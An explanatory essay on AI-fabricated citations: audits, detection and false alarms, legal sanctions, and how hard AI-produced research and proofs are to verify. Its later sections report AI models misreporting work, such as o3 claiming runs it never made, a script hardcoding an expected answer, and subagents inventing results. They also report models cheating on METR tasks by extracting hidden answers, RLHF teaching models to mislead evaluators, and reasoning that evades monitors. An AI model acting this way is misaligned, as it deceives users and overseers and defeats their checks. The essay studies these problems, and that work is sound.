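A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model without a search tool produces citations by combining names, title words and venues that tend to occur together in a field, rather than by looking them up. The topic makes certain surnames likely, the surnames and topic make certain title words likely, and all of these suggest a conference and a year. Each choice is sensible, but nothing in the process ensures that the pieces belong to the same paper.

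For a famous paper, the most likely continuation is often the real reference, because it appears many times in the model's training data. The training data contains much less about obscure papers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found signs that models learn some references only in part. When models without web search named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7%. They typically named the first author correctly and made up the others.

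PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026 because of an avoidable error in its references. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's two authors had the PubMed identifiers of the works they wanted to cite, asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references, and didn't check the results. Most of the dozen or so references in the published article could not be found in public databases. A database lookup would have returned the correct references almost instantly, whereas the digits of an identifier give a language model very little to predict from.

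### Why reviewers rarely look them up

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 usable replies. Of the respondents who were reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey is small, but the result is easy to believe. A typical paper at the computational linguistics conferences has 39 references, so spending two minutes on each would take 78 minutes. Most reviewers would reasonably prefer to spend that time on the paper's argument.

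A spot check would take much less time. Suppose a paper has 40 references, one of them fabricated, and each of four reviewers looks up five at random. Each has a 12.5% chance of picking the fake, and together they have about a 41% chance of finding it (1 − 0.875⁴). In this case extra reviewers help, because they can choose different references.

The detection rate in practice seems to be lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references survived. Reviewers, editors and copy-editors together had therefore removed only about 15%. This may slightly understate how much reviewers catch, because a preprint that a journal rejected over its references would not be in the sample unless another journal published it. Still, it is a rare measurement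 of how much peer review catches, and no such figure exists for forged patient data.

### How common they are

The largest audits that flag individual references come from a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University. According to the librarian Aaron Tay, the team tried to verify 97.1 million references with PubMed identifiers for a letter that The Lancet published in May 2026. It judged 4,046 of them fabricated, in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

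The share of papers affected and the number of fabricated references are easy to confuse. One paper in 277 is 36 papers per 10,000. If those papers averaged as many fabricated references as the affected papers in the whole audit (4,046 / 2,810, or 1.44), there would be about 52 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Both figures are per paper, not per reference. Over the whole audit, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated.

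In October 2026 the same team published a PNAS study of 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the university's announcement in Business News This Week, reports 1,135 fabricated references in 619 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

Audits of AI conferences have found much higher rates. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences in computational linguistics. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

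| Papers | References checked | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | Mainly those citing the field's own conferences or arXiv | 2.6% |
| Eight AI and security venues, 2025 (Xu and colleagues) | All | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | All | 1.1% |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | Those with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% |
| Science and engineering papers, early 2026 | Those with a DOI, a permanent code for a publication | 0.23% |

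Heavier use of language models by AI researchers can't be the main explanation, though they may well use them more than chemists do. In the PNAS study, only 0.11% of papers in computer science and AI were affected, less than in physics. The two Columbia audits checked only references with identifiers, so they would have missed every invented reference that lacked one, and their figures probably far underestimate the whole problem.

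Zhao and colleagues avoided this limitation by not trying to identify individual fakes. They searched for 111 million references from four large collections and measured how many they could not match to a real title. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. They treated the rate before language models became common as a baseline, and counted only the excess:

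fabricated references ≈ (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before) × number of references

For PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, this method gave an estimate of about 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in about three years. For all four collections, the estimate for 2025 was 146,932, assuming that the trends up to August continued to December. The method will overestimate if anything besides language models made references harder to match after 2022. The number of fabricated references is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but every audit that tracked them over time found a steep rise.

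### False alarms

An editor who wants to act on a fabricated reference has to know which one it is, so false alarms are a problem. A program that wrongly flagged only one genuine reference in 10,000 would be performing very well, but on 97.1 million references it would produce about 9,700 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 4,046 references that the Lancet audit judged fabricated, only 29% of its flags would be right.

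Programs usually compare the cited title with the closest title in a database. Sakai and colleagues counted the smallest number of single-character changes, d, that would turn one title into the other, and calculated

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

They flagged a reference if no title scored at least 0.9, so a 70-character title could contain seven wrong characters and still match. The threshold has to allow for scanning errors and typos, but a genuine title of that length with eight wrong characters would be flagged, and an invented title that differed from a real one by a single short word would pass.

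Their software flagged 2,950 papers, and they checked all of them by hand.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference could avoid most false accusations by acting only on papers with four or more flags. But it would catch only 59 of the 295 papers with confirmed fabrications (20%), because most had only one or two flags. To catch the rest, someone has to look at thousands of harmless mistakes. For Xu and colleagues, 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid.

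The Columbia team did better in its PNAS study. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. If that rate holds for all 1,135 flagged references, about 160 were false alarms, or one for every 134,000 of the 21.6 million references the team checked.

A correct reference can fail a check because the database is wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked references in computing education papers against the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes many of them. They examined 828 apparent mismatches by hand, and in 229 cases the paper was right and the ACM's copy of the reference was garbled. A program that relied on the ACM's copy would have counted these as errors in the papers.

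A database can also make a fabricated reference look real. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who searched for the paper would find an entry and might reasonably conclude that it existed. Tay also points out that such references predate language models.

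### Existing, supporting and being true

A reader wants to know whether a cited work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is right. Looking up the title answers only the first question. In 2015, a doctor warning a nursing mother about codeine could have cited Koren's Lancet report, which existed and supported the warning. The Lancet has since retracted it.

The second question has degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades citations on a six-step scale. Suppose that an author writes that a drug halves deaths from pneumonia:

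| Grade | What the cited paper might report |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | The bacteria in a soil sample |
| Peripheral | The price of the drug |
| Misreported | A 20% fall in deaths |
| Contradicted | A rise in deaths |
| Partially supported | Half as many deaths, but only among patients over 80 |
| Accurate | Half as many deaths among all patients |

The first four are major errors, and a program that looks up titles would approve all of them.

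Models that almost always cite real papers still often cite ones that do not fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 of their citations to works that existed. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the agent had cited the wrong paper. In a second set of grades, that last figure was 10.6%, so the grading is somewhat uncertain. On the first set of grades, more than half of the citations would pass an existence check without fully supporting the claim.

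Language models fabricate fewer citations when they can search the web, but the sources they cite may still not support their statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources, though GPT-4o is now an old model. The same review mentions the possible reason that a model doesn't always cite the source it got a statement from. It may write a sentence from memory and then attach a source that looks suitable.

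Software can also check whether a source supports the claim that cites it, but less reliably. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker set to catch 90% of unsupported claims in a test where the wrong sources were easy to recognise. The same setting caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, which were harder to detect.

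Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem. He is probably right. But human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims, and without a comparable figure for how often they do, it's hard to say how much worse language models have made the problem.

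### Are fabricated references disappearing?

In November 2026, two Stanford researchers, Queen and Zou, suggested that this problem belonged mainly to older models. Their paper, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 newer models. One finding came from a 2023 study in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews and 55% of its citations were fake. With the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation, so Queen and Zou classify the finding as expired.

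Topaz and colleagues had reported almost the opposite two months earlier. They gave 26 models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asked for the missing reference. The models made one up in 55.4% of responses, and the five models released in 2026 still did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but only because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it made one up 21.3% of the time.

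These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite only well-known papers, but in the Columbia test it had to find a reference for one particular sentence, without web search. The test may also have been unfairly hard, because the original reference was fabricated for 50 of the 69 passages, and there may be no real paper that fits such a passage well.

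An "expired" effect may also persist in part, since Queen and Zou use the word when a fifth or less of the original effect remains. If they measured the effect as the share of citations that are fake, a typical new model could still invent about one in ten, because a fifth of 55% is 11%. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which summarizes Nature's report, notes that their analysis is a blog post without peer review.

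Even if the newest models never invented a reference, invented references would keep appearing in papers for some time, because many people use older or cheaper models and a paper can take a year to be published. The rate in published papers was still rising in early 2026. If newer models also rarely invent references in everyday use, as in Queen and Zou's tests, the rate should start to fall over the next year or two, and the same audits could detect this. Authors may also check citations less carefully as models improve, and so be more likely to miss citations to real papers that don't support the claims they're cited for.

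### What journals, conferences and arXiv have done

The Columbia team recommends that journals check references automatically when authors submit a paper. 李 and 梅 report that the Science family of journals already does this. The check is clearly worthwhile, since it takes little effort and uses evidence that doesn't come from the author. But an author who gets a warning can replace the invented reference with the first real paper they find on a similar subject. The new reference will pass, although it may support the claim no better than the old one.

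The organisers of ICLR, another AI conference, used their 2026 guidance to warn authors against fabricated citations. GPTZero had found more than 50 in papers under review there, including some papers that reviewers rated 8 out of 10. ArXiv has introduced its first sanctions, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. ArXiv's moderators already rejected many of the worst manuscripts, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past them.

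Journals have been slow to act on published papers. When the Columbia team finished its PNAS study, journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers. Some authors have faced much harsher treatment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a Korean researcher received a three-year publication ban after 17 of about 40 references in a government-funded paper turned out to have errors. Researchers at another Korean institute withdrew their own paper after 11 of its references turned out to be invented.

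Retracting all 619 papers would be excessive. An invented reference for a background remark about the history of a method may not affect the results. It matters much more in a review article, because the cited studies are the evidence and doctors may base clinical guidelines on the review. An editor should therefore judge how much of the argument depends on the reference, which takes some expertise and can't be done by title matching.

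### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

In court, each side has a strong motive to find mistakes in the other's filings, a safeguard that journals lack. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury lawsuit against an airline in New York, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

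The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was. They then filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written these extracts too. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object in principle to lawyers using AI, but found that these lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

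The case attracted enormous publicity, but lawyers have kept doing the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the legal analyst Damien Charlotin had catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material. He was finding about five a day, up from two or three a month before he began the project a year earlier. At that pace the total would have passed 2,000 by mid-September. In October, *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) mentioned sanctions in over 2,000 court cases. That roughly matches the projection, although the decisions in the catalogue did not necessarily lead to sanctions.

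A catalogue of court decisions includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed, so some of the increase may have come from opponents and judges learning to look for them.

### Negligence or deception?

An author who cites a work implies that they have consulted it, so pasting in an unread reference misleads readers even if the work exists. But researchers were copying references from each other's papers long before language models, and few people would call all of them frauds. Most authors with one or two fabricated references were probably careless, since a deliberate forger would gain little from a lie that anyone can expose in a minute.

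An author who cites a nonexistent reference may not have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that people also copy faulty references from Google Scholar and reference managers, and argue that one nonexistent reference shouldn't automatically be penalized. One of the NeurIPS fabrications had appeared earlier in a draft of another paper. Ansari suspects that a model learned it from that draft, though a person could have copied it. Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced known fabrications and generally invented new ones.

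Carelessness is harder to excuse when the author knew the risk. Retraction Watch describes a psychologist who admitted that her paper contained false references. She said she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. She also said she knew AI tools could invent references and had kept some doubtful ones in her drafts to verify later. If her account is true, she did not intend to deceive anyone, but she knowingly left unverified references in a paper she was preparing for publication.

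The number of fabricated references in a paper is some guide to how seriously to take the case. In the PNAS study, 27 papers with five or more fabricated references accounted for over a third of the total, and Topaz says editors should treat them differently from papers with only one. Paper mills also produce fabricated references, so a long list of them is a good reason to ask whether the authors did the research at all.

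An editor can learn more by asking the author for a copy of the cited work, as the judge did in *Mata*. An author who garbled a real reference can send the PDF, and one who didn't check the reference can admit it. Sending a forged copy turns negligence into deception, but the editor can still look for the original independently.

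## AI systems that report work nobody watched

Readers can search for a made-up reference, but they usually have nothing to search for when an AI system falsely reports that it ran a program or checked a calculation.

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. This version had no tool for running code and could only write text, but it often claimed to have run code. In 71 conversations it claimed to have used its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

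In one conversation a user asked for a random prime number. o3 supplied one, claimed to have tested it with standard mathematical software and printed what looked like the program's output. The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up the digits. o3's next replies put this down to a typing error, then to a clipboard glitch that had lost the real prime. It couldn't recover the prime, it added, because it had already closed the program. (Some of the authors whom Carlisle asked for spreadsheets had similar luck with their hard drives.)

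o3 could have done all this without intending to deceive anyone. Transluce suggested one possible explanation, that OpenAI's software discarded the model's private reasoning after each reply. When a user asked how o3 had got a number, it would have had no record to consult, so it would have written the kind of explanation a programmer might give.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI replaced o3 long ago and now tests new models for this behaviour, publishing the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test much like Transluce's, in which the model gets a task that needs a web search but has no working search tool. The model fails if its final message leaves out that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. In a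 second test, on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not done.

Users can't infer from these ratios how often to expect a false report. OpenAI picked the coding tasks because they tend to provoke dishonest answers, and it left out the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such answers.

To estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply and used another model to look for misbehaviour. In this simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI compared many kinds of misbehaviour without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few differences would look significant by chance. The simulation's estimates were also typically off by a factor of 1.5,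 which is about the size of the improvement, though some of that error should cancel out when the same simulation compares two models.

The results were worse when OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself. It was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though such actions were still rare. OpenAI also saw it fabricate research results. In one case, it updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its own reasoning contradicted this. The script it had written assigned the expected answer instead of calculating it.

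False reports therefore seem to be getting rarer in conversation, but an agent working alone for hours has more chances to make one. All these figures come from a company testing its own products.

### Asking again and reading the log

A user who doubts a model's report can ask whether it really ran the code, but the reply is author-controlled evidence because it comes from the same model. If the model wrote a false report because that sounded like the most likely answer, it may write a false confirmation for the same reason. ChatGPT gave a false confirmation when the lawyers in *Mata* asked whether a case was real.

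Better evidence comes from the harness, the software that runs commands for the model. A language model can't run anything by itself. It writes a request, such as a command to run a script, and the harness carries it out and returns the output as text. The harness can log every command and output. If the model reports that its code passed 12 tests but the log contains no command that ran any tests, the report is false, however detailed it is.

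o3's story about the laptop would fail against such a log. A human researcher might really have done some of the work on another computer, but a model can act only through its harness.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A second answer | The model | Whether the model repeats its claim |
| The reasoning it writes before answering | The model | Sometimes, a plan to misreport |
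| A research diary kept by an agent | The model | What the agent recorded about its own work |
| The harness's log | The surrounding software | Which commands ran and what came back |
| A rerun on another computer | The checker | Whether the code produces the reported result |

A log is independent only if the agent can't edit it. Many agents can change any file on the computer they work on, so the harness should save its log somewhere else. Someone outside the company that runs the model may have to ask the company for the log, in which case the company controls the evidence, as an author does.

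Someone also has to read what the commands did. A log might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol's script for the equation ran without errors, and a hurried checker could have taken that as confirmation. When the user challenged the claim, the model looked at the script and reported that the supposed calculation had never produced the result. Asking again helped in this case because there was a script to check, and the user could have opened it too.

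The model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors rely on heavily as evidence, can differ from its answer to the user. In tests with broken tools, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning might contain a plan to disclose the failure, while its final answer presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that saw only the reasoning missed these cases.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

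People who judge AI output often have only a few minutes and no log of how it was produced. This matters during training as well as afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve of wrong answers, training can reward those too.

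Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers could already mark both reliably because several people without a time limit had settled the right answers to the questions, and each coding problem came with about 34 tests.

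The evaluators had less information. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after RLHF |
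|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they weren't putting in less effort.

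When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, and that RLHF does less harm when the reward is accurate.

Other researchers later examined the published code and posted a critique on LessWrong, a discussion forum. They reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. They accepted that rewarding human approval can in principle encourage misleading answers, but their critique makes the increases in the table look much less reliable.

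Before the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators who knew that some outputs were wrong, and earned more for spotting them, still accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong ones. These figures don't depend on whether the RLHF worked properly. The models were tiny by current standards, and an expert with several hours would surely do better, but many people who use AI at work check its output about as quickly as these evaluators did.

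### One model with three time horizons

Even when scoring is automatic and doesn't depend on an evaluator's patience, someone has to decide what counts as doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

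METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
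|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR trusts |

A simplified calculation shows how one scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose that the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. Rearranging gives

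h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

In a hypothetical test where b = 0.5 and every task lasts 8 hours, a model solves 55% of the tasks honestly, cheats on 25% and fails the other 20%. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate p of 55% and a horizon of 12 hours. Excluding the tasks it cheated on gives a p of about 73% and a horizon of about 60 hours, and counting them as successes gives 80% and 128 hours. Counting cheating as success rather than failure less than doubles the success rate but makes the horizon more than ten times longer, because the formula extrapolates to tasks much longer than any in the test.

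None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. But the 11.3 hours estimated under that rule could also be too high, because METR can mark down only the cheating it detects. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how well the model finds answers that the testers meant to hide.

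METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model METR was testing.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that the review was meant only to protect confidential information. But it also tells readers that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the evaluation is not robust formal oversight.

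METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI was evidently able to notice. It added that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. About two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work. It also reported that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, where OpenAI's monitor looks for misbehaviour. The monitor may therefore have missed more misbehaviour, which could explain some of the drop. The search and coding tests score the final message, so this explanation doesn't apply to them, although a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Astra may well be more honest than its predecessor, but these results can't show by how much.

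### Research graded by people who had already done it

METR's tasks have right answers, but an agent that writes a research paper has to choose its own experiments and decide what they show, and a hidden test suite can't check those decisions.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review what the agents wrote. These reviewers could judge the work properly because they had spent months on the same questions.

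One question was whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing for experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. The second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

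Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and the code, and found no experiments that the agents had concealed or misrepresented in the papers. The agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and had supplied code to reproduce every result. A checker who compared the papers with the logs and reran the code might have passed the papers. They were bad because the experiments were too small and the conclusions were too strong, problems that a log doesn't show.

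The logs contained five cases in which subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five. That is encouraging, but a misreport that both the main agent and the human readers missed would not have been counted. The project had only five runs, and nine people worked on the log analysis, with some help from AI.

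One of those runs repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, in case the first setup had limited the agents. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and showed most of the same weaknesses, but it reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-wrote the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could have lowered the scores, but the main objection to the alarm paper, that a few failed attempts don't prove something is impossible, is easy to assess without trusting Nguyen. An AI reviewer had made the same criticism of the draft.

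### When no such expert exists

Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of review needs experts on the question and days of their time, which is why they studied only two papers. If an expert needs two days per paper, reviewing 1,000 papers would take about nine working years. The experts had already done months of research for their own papers, so that work didn't add to the review time. But this also means the check works best on questions that somebody has already answered, where an agent's answer is least useful.

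For a new question, a developer could send the agent's paper to ordinary peer review, which is cheaper but much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Readers would need to know how many papers the developer had submitted, and usually only the developer can tell them.

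AI reviewers are even cheaper. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were bad. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but a tool that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. So an agent that can choose which review to mention has some control over that evidence too.

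In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof, but in other fields someone still has to judge whether the work answers the question. One way to measure how well reviewers do this is to plant known errors in some papers and count how many they catch. If they find 18 of 20, their detection rate for planted errors is about 90%.

Detection rates could be much lower for natural errors than for deliberate ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of bad output in a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%, when tested on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

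## Mathematics too large to review: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mathematicians who read a proof have all the evidence in front of them, unlike the reviewers of the Surgisphere papers. But nobody has time to read 722 proofs, many of them more than 100 pages long.

The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the 40-page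 list of abstracts overwhelming.

### How many came with formal proofs

Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On the day of the release, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, or 34% of the 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, which would be roughly 156. OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs, so the higher figure may come from a later count. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification.

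OpenAI had done better in August, when it published ten results with a formal proof of each, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. In October it warned that the unformalised results might contain errors, and promised to post corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. He has a good case. If 58% of the families have no formal proof, and two experts each spend a month on every one of those, reviewing them would take 36 years of work. OpenAI says formalising and verifying an earlier, very famous proof took 17 hours. Some of the new results may be much harder to formalise, but OpenAI was better placed than its readers to find out.

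### What mathematicians have found since

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. It says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals. If the audit found that error, OpenAI could have finished auditing before it published.

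Within a day, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, had changed. Hardly anyone had read the rest, so this figure isn't an error rate. The blogger thezvi argues in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model must be fairly good at verifying its own work, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find mistakes in it and have found few. This argument is reasonable for the famous problems but weaker for manuscripts that experts are unwilling to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal proof.

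Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help people estimate how many of the unformalised proofs are wrong. Suppose the model really solved 350 of its 4,000 problems, and for 1% of the other 3,650 it wrote a wrong proof that looked right. About 37 of its 387 apparent solutions would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. If it had solved the same 350 out of only 500 problems, with the same 1% rate for the rest, one or two would be wrong.

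Asking another model to check a result isn't much of a shortcut. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". This was a check of plausibility, which a surprising but correct theorem could fail.

The result that experts have examined most closely concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a manuscript claiming a weaker result, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. In a second manuscript, the claimed bound is 11/12.

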